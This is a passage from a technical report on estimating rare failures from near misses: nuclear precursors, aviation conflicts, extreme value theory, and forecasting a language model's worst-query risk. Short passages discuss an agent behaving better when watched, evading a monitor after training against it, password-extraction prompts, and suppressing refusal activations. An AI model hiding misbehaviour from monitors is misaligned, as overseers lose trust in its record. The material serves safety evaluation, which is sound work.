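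*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make autonomous vehicles safe enough. Where there are too many narrow kinds of event to list, Koopman wants the vehicle to detect that its situation is unfamiliar. Robotaxi companies already use remote staff to help with confusing situations, but the car must first request help, and Koopman points out that learned systems tend to be overconfident in just those situations.

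### What a long record can show

A catastrophe that is rare in any one year can happen often enough over centuries to leave a useful record. Since 1500, 11 wars, famines and epidemics have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That is a rate of about 2% a year, with a Poisson interval of roughly 1% to 4%, which is more precise than most estimates of agent failure rates.

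For events that kill at least 1% of people, the frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, which is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1. Events that kill at least 10% would then have about a 0.2% chance of occurring each year, or 5% in 25 years. At that rate, five centuries contain only one such event on average, so the estimate relies on the pattern among smaller catastrophes. If this pattern continued up to the death of everyone, events that killed more than 10% would account for half of the expected deaths from all events above 1%.

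These rates are informative because the record is long, the same kinds of catastrophe recur, and historians are unlikely to overlook the death of one person in a hundred. They are still uncertain, because older death tolls are partly guesswork and catastrophes have been less frequent since about 1960. Better food production may have lowered the rate permanently, but even if the rate were still 2% a year, there would be a 30% chance of 60 years without a catastrophe.

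Insurers similarly use a century of hurricane tracks to price storm cover. Gesmann warns that climate change is making those tracks a less reliable guide. With learned agents, conditions change far faster and the record covers only a few years.

None of the 11 catastrophes came from a new technology going wrong. Since people have introduced a great many technologies, this is some reason not to assume that any particular one will cause a catastrophe. It is little evidence about a technology that differs from earlier ones in important ways, such as an agent that can copy itself. The historical rate is a sensible starting point for estimating that risk, but any adjustment for those differences has to be based on something other than the historical record.

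### Events that would leave no observers

No record can include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the historical record therefore makes such events look less likely than they are.

Suppose the risk of extinction is either 10% or 0.1% per century. Humanity has a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries at the higher risk and a 99% chance at the lower. But in both cases, anyone who looks back after ten centuries sees a record with no extinction, so the record seems to be no evidence of which risk is correct.

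*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, rejects the claim of bias. In the example, survival is 2.8 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. If people may count their own survival as evidence, a clean record favours the lower risk, just as it would for any other event. Philosophers disagree about whether people may do this, but even if they may, ten safe centuries are only modest evidence that the risk is low.

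The dispute hardly affects today's records of cars and coding agents, because their failures leave plenty of witnesses. But a more ordinary form of the problem does affect these records. For example, if an agent destroys a start-up's only copy of its data and the firm closes, a survey of the agent's current customers will not include that firm.

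## Using near misses and precursors to estimate accidents that have not happened

A record with no catastrophes may still contain precursors, the safety engineering term for events in which some of the steps towards a catastrophe occurred. For example, if a reactor's relief valve sticks open and an operator shuts off the leak in time, the record will include a valve failure but no accident. An event tree can combine the frequencies of such partial failures, safeguard by safeguard, to estimate the frequency of the whole accident.

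### From partial failures to an accident rate

Suppose an event that could start an accident occurs 4 times per million hours of operation. The first safeguard fails 1 time in 50 and the second 1 time in 20. If they fail independently, the accident rate is

4/1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 4 per billion hours.

In 100 million hours of operation, an operator would see about 400 starting events and eight failures of the first safeguard, but would have a 67% chance of never seeing the accident.

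The 1 in 20 has to be the probability that the second safeguard fails when the first has already failed, as with the coding agent's backup. If the first failure raises that probability to 1 in 2, the accident rate is 40 per billion hours, ten times higher. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives floods and earthquakes as examples of events that can link failures, because they strike every component at once.

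The operator's own record provides little evidence about how often the second safeguard fails, because the safeguard had to act only about eight times in those 100 million hours. If it worked every time, a failure chance of 1 in 2 is implausible, but the 95% upper limit is still 31%. If the other two numbers are taken as known, that limit allows up to 25 accidents per billion hours. The 3/n bound, which uses only the absence of accidents, is 30 per billion hours, so the tree lowers the bound only slightly.

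The tree gives a much lower figure only if there is other evidence about the second safeguard, such as a thousand tests in which it failed 50 times. The tests should recreate whatever made the first safeguard fail, to see whether the second still works.

### The nuclear precursor program

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made these calculations for decades. A review group advised it in 1978 to analyse precursors as they appeared, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program works.

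Nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory reads the reports, recently about 100 to 200 a year, and keeps those that meet at least one criterion, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. This screening removes about 85% of them. An analyst reviews the rest and, where necessary, adjusts that plant's risk model to match what happened. The analyst sets equipment that failed as failed in the model, but keeps the usual probability of failure for equipment that worked.

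The analyst can then make two calculations:

- If something happened that could have started an accident, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given that event.
- If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, the analyst calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

As an invented example of the second calculation, suppose that losing one emergency generator raises a plant's core-damage rate from 10 to 50 per million years. If the generator is out of order for three months, the added probability is

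(50 − 10)/1,000,000 × 0.25 = 10 in a million.

The NRC classes events at or above 1 in a million as precursors, and reports those at or above 1 in 1,000 to Congress as significant precursors. The three-month outage would therefore be a precursor, but a one-week outage would not, because it would add only about 0.8 in a million.

Starting events can have a higher threshold for counting as precursors, so that routine shutdowns don't fill the list. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 did not count because its core-damage probability was 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

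Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator fails its monthly test and is found to have been inoperable since the previous test. For five days of that month, the other generator was out for maintenance, so both were unavailable at once. Neither outage looks alarming by itself. Plants often don't have to report the failure of one unit when another can do the same job, so analysts can miss such overlaps.

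### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off the water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open and let cooling water escape. About 25 minutes later, an operator realised what had happened and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* makes the operator's action the last branch of its event tree.

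Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and this time the core was badly damaged before the operators understood the problem. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the earlier event, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events started almost identically.

The NRC puts the probability of core damage at Davis-Besse in 1977 at 1 in 1,000. It had no precursor program at the time, so the estimate came too late to warn anyone. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which left much less heat to remove. An analyst would have had to recalculate the probability to estimate the risk from the same fault at another plant running at full power.

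The NRC's list of significant precursors provides a rough check on the agency's models. The core-damage probabilities of the 49 events from 1973 to 2002 add up to about 1.0, and US nuclear power plants had one core-damage accident in that period. The match is only weak evidence that the models are accurate, because a single accident is compatible with any expected number from 0.03 to 5.6. The total also depends heavily on two events, a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry (0.4) and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco (0.3).

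In 2024, the NRC received 165 reports, examined 24 of them more closely and found nine precursors, plus a tenth that had no report. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74 precursors, the lowest for any ten-year period of the program. Two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the risk from all 74, so the number of precursors in a year is a poor measure of that year's risk.

### The collision near Washington

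On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River as the airliner was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The Air Current describes a nearly identical close call at the same place in May 2013, when an airliner broke off its landing and narrowly missed a helicopter.

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) collects what the various safety systems had recorded about airliners and helicopters near the airport:

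| What counted as an event | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Within 1,000 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| Within 500 feet, on the same routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
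| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports of close calls | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Near misses in the Army's reporting system | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The 15,214 events occurred in 944,179 flight operations, or 1.6% of them. Many may have been routine, since the radar data do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight and had agreed to keep clear. Price (2026) points out in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

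Even the 85 closest encounters, about 26 a year, do not by themselves give a collision rate. A collision would happen about every 38 years if one in 1,000 such encounters ended in one, and about every four years if one in 100 did. Statisticians can try to estimate this proportion from how close the encounters came.

The layout of the route gave a clearer warning than any of these counts. A helicopter at its 200-foot limit over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33. Over 13 months in 2024 and early 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route exceeded the limit at least once. In event-tree terms, the altitude limit failed as a safeguard on about half of these flights, which left pilots and controllers to keep the aircraft apart, often at night.

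Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The rate of these orders is a common measure of risk, but it left out the airspace near Reagan National where an airliner and a helicopter later collided. The system gives no orders below about 900 feet, and the helicopters' limit on that part of the route was 200 feet. By this measure, the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights nearby compared with 21.7 nationwide.

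The warnings were also scattered. Neither the airline nor its pilots' union had identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, although military flights made up 79% of helicopter traffic on the nearby routes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had the radar data but did not routinely add up the encounters. Price notes that a working group's proposed changes to the route were not adopted. The NTSB's probable cause for the accident included the FAA's failure to review the data and act on recommendations.

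This record looks more conclusive in hindsight than it was. To judge how well such counts predict collisions, we would also need counts from airports that never had a collision.

### Whether minor and major accidents share causes

The idea that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance. In the 1930s he concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. Many companies took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent deaths in proportion.

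Heinrich's original data are lost, so nobody can check the ratio. The more serious objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) reports this from a study sponsored by seven large companies. The Safety Mag gives Krause's example of two workers with the same bruise. One fell off a railcar and could have died, while the other bumped into somebody in a hallway. Preventing hallway collisions would improve the company's injury statistics without making the railcars safer.

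In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) report that other studies have found evidence both for and against the idea. They used records from 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next.

| Each additional event of this type | Change in the odds of a death next year | After allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
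|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Much of the raw effect comes from mine size, because mines with more workers have more incidents of every kind. After accounting for size, ten additional events without injury would raise the odds of a death by about 22%, which is small but not negligible.

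Events without injury predicted deaths when most injuries did not. This may be because mines have to report such events only if they are dangerous in themselves, such as fires, explosions, roof falls and hoist failures. A strained back can keep a miner off work for weeks without any chance of killing anyone. This suggests sorting near misses by the harm they could have done, which takes more judgement than sorting them by actual harm.

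### Danger or resilience

A near miss shows that one safeguard failed and that something else, perhaps luck, prevented the harm. People can therefore read it as a warning or as proof that the system works. The right reading depends on what one expected beforehand.

Suppose a coding agent's owner expects one bad deletion a year to get past the permission check. The backup has failed in one of ten earlier restorations, so the owner expects 0.1 permanent losses a year. Over the next year, ten bad deletions get past the check, and the backup restores the data every time. The backup's estimated failure rate falls to one in 20. But if the owner now expects ten such deletions a year, the expected number of permanent losses rises to 10 × 1/20 = 0.5 a year, five times the earlier estimate, even though the backup never failed that year.

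An owner who had expected ten such deletions a year would have started with an estimate of one permanent loss a year, and the same ten events would have halved that estimate.

People under pressure tend to take near misses as reassurance. Paté-Cornell writes that before BP's 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew ignored several near misses and hoped that the well, which had not yet failed catastrophically, would not do so on their watch. Airlines have a better record. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016) that US airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after those where the danger was less apparent.

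### Precursors for a software agent

The NRC's two calculations also apply to the hypothetical coding agent from the start of this report, which tries to delete a live database once in 10,000 tasks. Its permission check fails one time in ten, and when it does, the backup fails one time in 100.

If a check misses 1 in 10 delete commands and the backup fails 1 time in 100, a delete command that the check blocks is a precursor with a 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent loss. If the command gets through and the backup restores the data, the chance was 1 in 100. If the investigation finds that the agent's password also opened the backups, the chance may have been 1 in 2, and the owner should treat the incident as an emergency even though it caused only a brief outage.

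A fault in a safeguard can also be a precursor, even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose the backup fails unnoticed for 30 days while the agent completes 1,000 tasks a day. Over that time, an average of 0.3 deletions would get past the check, so the owner would run a 26% risk of permanent loss. If no deletion got past the check, an incident database would have no entry for that month. To find such cases, the owner has to record the state of the safeguards as well as the agent's actions.

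Some serious incidents with agents have had precursors. OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But the number of warnings to expect depends on how many working safeguards stand between an action and the harm. In the coding agent's tree, the owner would see about 900 blocked commands and 99 restored deletions for every permanent loss. With a shared password and a backup that fails half the time, the owner would see only 18 blocked commands and one restored deletion for each loss. The first deletion to pass the check would then have an even chance of destroying the data permanently.

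If an agent can make irreversible payments without anyone's approval, there may be no warning before an accident, because the first mistaken payment is itself the accident. There may also be no useful warning when agents act quickly. The operators at Davis-Besse had 25 minutes to find the stuck valve, but a thousand copies of an agent could carry out the same bad instruction before anyone reads the first alert.

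Unlike a valve, an agent might also hide its precursors by behaving better when it is watched. If it pursued a goal its developers did not want, and could tell when it was being monitored, it might make no attempt until it expected to succeed, and its record until then would look like that of a safe agent.

Correcting the behavior behind near misses can make the record harder to interpret. If developers train an agent against every forbidden action that a monitor catches, the number of alerts will probably fall. The agent may have stopped attempting forbidden actions, or it may now attempt only those the monitor misses. Developers can test the monitor by planting forbidden actions and counting how many it catches, but this test covers only the kinds of action they have thought of.

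## Extrapolating from near-failures to the worst cases

In the counts of close encounters near Reagan National, a helicopter 1,400 feet from an airliner falls in the same category as one 100 feet away. The distances themselves are more informative. Each distance is a risk score, a continuous measure of how close a system came to failure that is available even when nothing failed. With extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, analysts can use risk scores to estimate how often failures will occur, even before one has occurred.

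### Three shapes of tail

Suppose an analyst takes many samples of the same size and keeps only the largest value from each. If the values are independent draws from one distribution, and the distribution of the rescaled maxima settles into a fixed shape as the samples grow, that shape must be Fréchet, Gumbel or reverse Weibull.

A related result uses every value above a high threshold, which wastes less data. Under the same conditions, the amount y by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

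P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is in the same units as the score. The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly extreme values become rare:

- If ξ is positive (Fréchet), the tail is heavy, like that of the Pareto distribution. The Pareto exponent is 1/ξ, so losses with an exponent of 1.2 have a ξ of about 0.83.
- If ξ is zero (Gumbel), the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. Normal distributions also belong to this group.
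- If ξ is negative (reverse Weibull), no value can exceed the threshold by more than σ ÷ |ξ|.

### From traffic conflicts to crashes

In road-safety research, a traffic conflict is a close call between road users. A common risk score for conflicts is time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Researchers negate it so that higher scores mean more danger and a crash has a score of zero.

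Suppose an intersection has 1,000 conflicts a year with less than 1.5 seconds to collision, and the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds. A crash has zero seconds to collision, so it is 1.5 seconds past the threshold, or five times the scale. Each conflict therefore has a (1 + 5ξ)^(−1/ξ) chance of being a crash.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a conflict is a crash | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |
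| 0 | 0.7% | 7 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Small errors in ξ therefore change the answer greatly. An estimate of ξ from 100 conflicts has a 95% interval of about ±0.2, which is too wide to reliably distinguish between these rows.

In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko tried this on right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. Their score was the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* describes the data, which were eight-hour recordings of traffic at selected intersections. At seven of the 12 sites, the crash estimate fell within the range compatible with the site's crash history. That is encouraging for a few hours of observation, although such ranges are wide when crashes are few.

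According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), the method has three advantages over counting conflicts and converting the count into crashes. It does not assume a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. It estimates the chance of a crash from how much the scores vary, without any crash data. The score also defines precisely what counts as a conflict. But the method assumes that the underlying process is smooth enough to extrapolate, so crashes have to be more extreme versions of the near misses. This assumption would fail at an intersection where most conflicts involve impatient drivers who brake late and most crashes involve drivers who never saw the other car.

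In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) checked the method against police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023 at five intersections in Leeds. They simulated an hour of morning traffic at each intersection five times, using two models of how people drive. One follows handwritten rules, and the other learned from more than 1,000 hours of traffic recorded in 19 countries.

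Crash predictions based on the learned model's conflicts were consistent with the real crash record. The rule-based model's conflicts gave no meaningful predictions, which the researchers attribute to the model not being calibrated to these intersections. Counting the crashes in the learned model's simulations predicted real crashes poorly. Its training data would have contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so it could reproduce near misses much better than crashes. For a simulator of this kind, extrapolating from near misses can therefore work better than counting simulated crashes.

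"In line with the real record" is a lenient standard when there are so few crashes. If an intersection had three crashes in those three years, any prediction between 0.2 and 2.9 crashes a year would be within the 95% interval.

Driverless cars can also supply data on conflicts, since their sensors track their surroundings. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues that used such data to estimate short-term crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

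### Forecasting a language model's worst query

A language model has no distance to a collision, but it does have a probability of misbehaving. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability p as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of 1% will usually look safe to a tester who asks it once. They convert p into a risk score:

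score = −log(−log p).

With natural logarithms, a p of 1% has a score of −1.5, 50% a score of 0.4, and 99% a score of 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so the forecast score can keep rising while p stays below 100%.

The next step is to estimate how rare each high score is. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

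log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b,

and extend it to rarer queries. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a p of 1.1% and one in 1,000 reaches 6.6%. The score rises by 0.51 between these two points, so it should rise by another 0.51 each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| How rare the query is | −log p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4.51 | −1.51 | 1.1% |
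| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 2.72 | −1.00 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1.64 | −0.49 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 37% |

The forecast does not require any observed failures. If the tester asked each of the ten riskiest queries once, there would be about a 77% chance that none produced the behaviour.

The straight line comes from the Gumbel case. If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of queries above a high score x is approximately e^(−(x − μ)/β). The logarithm of that share is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x. Fitting the line therefore means assuming ξ is zero. The argument that language models should fall into this case is only an analogy. A model's log-loss falls as a power of the amount of optimisation in training, and searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation.

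### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

These forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Because 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average.

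The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The method outperformed the simpler one at forecasting what share of queries would exceed a given p. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than three for the simpler method. The researchers also forecast whether a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) would make Claude choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

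In most of the misuse tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any answers. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this p understates the danger. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They were right in 75% of cases.

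None of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand queries to a billion would require six. The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why such a forecast goes wrong. They split its error into three main parts:

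| Part of the error | Cause | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank noise | The highest scores in a small sample are rarer or more common than their rank implies | Usually too high |
| Curvature | The tail is not a straight line | Too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, too high if it is lighter |
| Missing group | Deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation lacks | Too low |

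Rank noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from the scale of the tail, so the analyst can calculate it in advance. With 44 evaluation prompts and 891 in deployment, the average forecast is too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. It equals the value one should expect for about 2.7 times as many deployment prompts. Assigning rarities to the ten scores differently can remove this bias, but not the random scatter. The other two parts depend on the model and on the inputs.

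To test the forecast on real prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The risk score was the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested 11 openly available models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples.

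The forecast was too low for all 11 models. The median forecast made from 44 prompts understated the highest probability by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Each factor is for the deployment size at which that model's forecast was worst, so errors at other sizes were smaller. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

This result is much worse than the one Jones and colleagues reported, probably in part because the evaluations were smaller. The prompts also differed. A single model had written all the queries about a given substance from the same instructions, whereas people write many kinds of toxic prompts, some of them rare.

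The forecast was too high on average for four other scores on WildChat, including reply length and a classifier's toxicity rating, so adding a safety margin to every forecast would not be a reliable fix. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that three of these scores flatten out near an upper limit, while the line continues past it.

### Why a better forecaster cannot fix a missing group

Suppose two models behave identically on ordinary prompts, but one also gives dangerous answers when a request is in a rare dialect. An evaluation without that dialect produces the same scores for both. A forecast based only on those scores must be the same for both models, so it will be wrong about at least one.

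A more flexible curve, such as a generalized Pareto fit, can reduce the error from curvature because it estimates the shape parameter ξ instead of setting it to zero, but it still has no information about the dialect. Using past errors to correct forecasts fails for the same reason, unless scores on common prompts happen to indicate how the model behaves on rare ones.

An evaluation can also look almost identical to deployment by the usual statistical measures and still give a badly wrong prediction. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this by adding a group of very risky inputs that makes up only two in every N deployment inputs, such as two in a billion queries. As N grows, two standard measures of the difference between evaluation and deployment shrink towards zero, but the gap between the true one-in-N score and the evaluation's prediction can be arbitrarily large.

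### Training the model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. Their training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set.
2. Fit the line to the highest evaluation scores.
3. Measure how far the line misses the highest deployment scores.
4. Adjust the model to reduce that error, while penalising changes to its ordinary behaviour.

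A model could become easier to forecast by becoming uniformly dangerous. One run had no safeguard against this and also used the same split throughout. Its forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak on new tests rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore adjusts a score only when that would lower it.

The first experiment was a password game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had instructions never to reveal a password, and each prompt was an attempt to extract it. Only three of the 935 test prompts for each password were of the most dangerous kind, which a program had optimised against the model. A random evaluation set of 44 prompts contains none of these three 87% of the time.

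Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which means the typical miss fell from a factor of about 57 to a factor of less than two. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. The first kind of training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training the model only to leak less.

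The second experiment used an agent that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About one layout in 650 contained many traps, and the rest contained none. The risk score was the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible result. An evaluation of 96 layouts had about a 14% chance of including one with traps, while 1,920 deployment layouts contained about three.

| Method in the gridworld | Reduction in squared forecast error | With a correction afterwards | Worst shortfall, as a share of its original value |
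|---|---|---|---|
| Training for forecastability | 14 times | 52 times | 29% |
| Ordinary training for better results | 15 times | 26 times | 38% |

Without the correction, ordinary training made the agent just as easy to forecast. The case for the new method is therefore stronger in the password game.

The method still has the problem of missing groups. The training sets contained optimised prompts and layouts with traps, so the model could learn to handle them. The forecast can still miss a rare kind of input that the developers do not know about and that never appears in training. The experiments tested only new examples of the kinds of passwords and layouts that the model had trained on, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

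Training against a risk score can also make the score meaningless. In early runs on the WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models the researchers checked answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. The researchers do not count those runs as evidence for the method. A gentler version that keeps the model close to its original behaviour reduced the squared error on WildChat by a factor of 3.2. Its models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

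They also checked whether a model trained on the password game had just learned to leak the password later in its reply, where it would not affect the score. In 8,064 sampled replies, an untrained model with 4 billion parameters leaked the password 388 times, and the trained model never did.

### Measuring the risk of a single query

All these forecasts need a value of p for each query, and estimating a small p by sampling takes many answers. If p is one in 10,000, a tester needs about 10,000 answers to see one failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a quick test misses such failures. The researchers gave models a standard set of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they sampled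 10,000 answers to each.

Their April 2026 method uses importance sampling on the answers to reduce the number of samples needed. They create a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activations, for example by suppressing the pattern associated with refusals. They sample answers from this version, use another model to identify the harmful ones, and weight those to estimate how often the original model would produce them.

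Suppose the less safe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. A sample of 500 answers from the less safe version then contains about 250 harmful ones. Each gets a weight of 1/5,000, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

Making the model too unsafe worsens the estimate, because its answers stop resembling the original's and the weights become very uneven. The researchers therefore try making it unsafe to different degrees on a small share of the queries. They also blend the two models, or let the less safe one start an answer and the original finish it. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

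Angell and colleagues studied how much the wording of a request matters. They had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated p rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. A low p for one wording is therefore weak evidence about what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

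The estimates also predicted the worst-case risk among rewordings that the forecast had not used, but this was an easy test. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to evaluation and 70% to deployment, so nearly every request had versions in both sets, and the deployment set was only a little more than twice as large as the evaluation set.

The method needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. The judge can be wrong, and the sample can still miss harmful answers that the less safe version seldom gives. The experiments used small, fixed sets of requests, and the models tested answer once without a separate reasoning stage. To apply the method to a coding agent, which takes many steps, researchers would have to simulate how its user or environment responds to each step.

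### Checks before using a forecast

An analyst can test some of the assumptions on the scores already collected. The easiest check is to vary the threshold, for instance by fitting the line to the highest 10, 20 and 50 scores. Suppose that in the earlier example one query in ten reaches a p of 0.01%. A line through the one-in-10 and one-in-100 points then gives a forecast p of 59% for one query in 100,000, compared with 37% from the original line. A difference this large suggests the tail is curved. A higher threshold reduces the error from curvature but leaves fewer scores to fit, so the forecast becomes noisier.

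A more direct test is to forecast extremes in held-out data. With 10,000 scored queries, the analyst can fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the highest score among the other 9,000, and repeat this with many random splits to measure how large the errors are and how often the forecast is too low. The results are evidence about extrapolating from 1,000 queries to 9,000, but much weaker evidence about extrapolating from 10,000 to a billion.

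Neither check can reveal a group of inputs that is absent from the 10,000 queries. To look for one, the analyst should first read the queries with the highest scores. If most of them share an unusual feature, such as a particular language or file type, that group needs its own evaluation and line. The analyst should then compare the evaluation with logs from real use, list the kinds of input missing from the evaluation, and score examples of each. By the 3/n bound, a kind of input that never appears among 1,000 random queries could still make up 0.3% of use, or 3 million queries a day in a service that answers a billion.

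## Combining the record with expert judgement and checking the result

Even a good extrapolation leaves some branches of a risk model without a probability. A specialist can often estimate the missing probabilities, and Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising those estimates as the agent's record grows.

### Updating an expert's estimate

Suppose an engineer expects a warehouse robot to have one ordinary failure, such as a dropped load, per 100,000 hours. An analyst gives this opinion the weight of one event, which means treating it like a record of one failure in 100,000 hours. If failures follow the Poisson model, the updated failure rate is

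(events behind the opinion + failures observed) ÷ (hours behind the opinion + hours observed).

After 400,000 hours without a failure, the estimated failure rate is (1 + 0) ÷ (100,000 + 400,000), or one failure per 500,000 hours. With one failure in that time, it would be one per 250,000 hours.

The estimate depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives the opinion. If the same opinion had been given the weight of ten events, it would count as a million hours, and the clean record would lower the estimate only to one failure per 140,000 hours.

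Now suppose two experts disagree about the risk of a catastrophe, such as a fire that destroys the warehouse. One puts it at 1 in 10 million per hour and the other at 1 in 1 billion. The chance of the same 400,000 hours passing without a catastrophe is 96% if the higher figure is right, and almost 100% if the lower one is. Someone who found the two figures equally believable beforehand should now favour the lower one by only 51% to 49%. It would take about 30 million hours without a catastrophe to favour it by 20 to 1.

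### Conservative Bayesian inference

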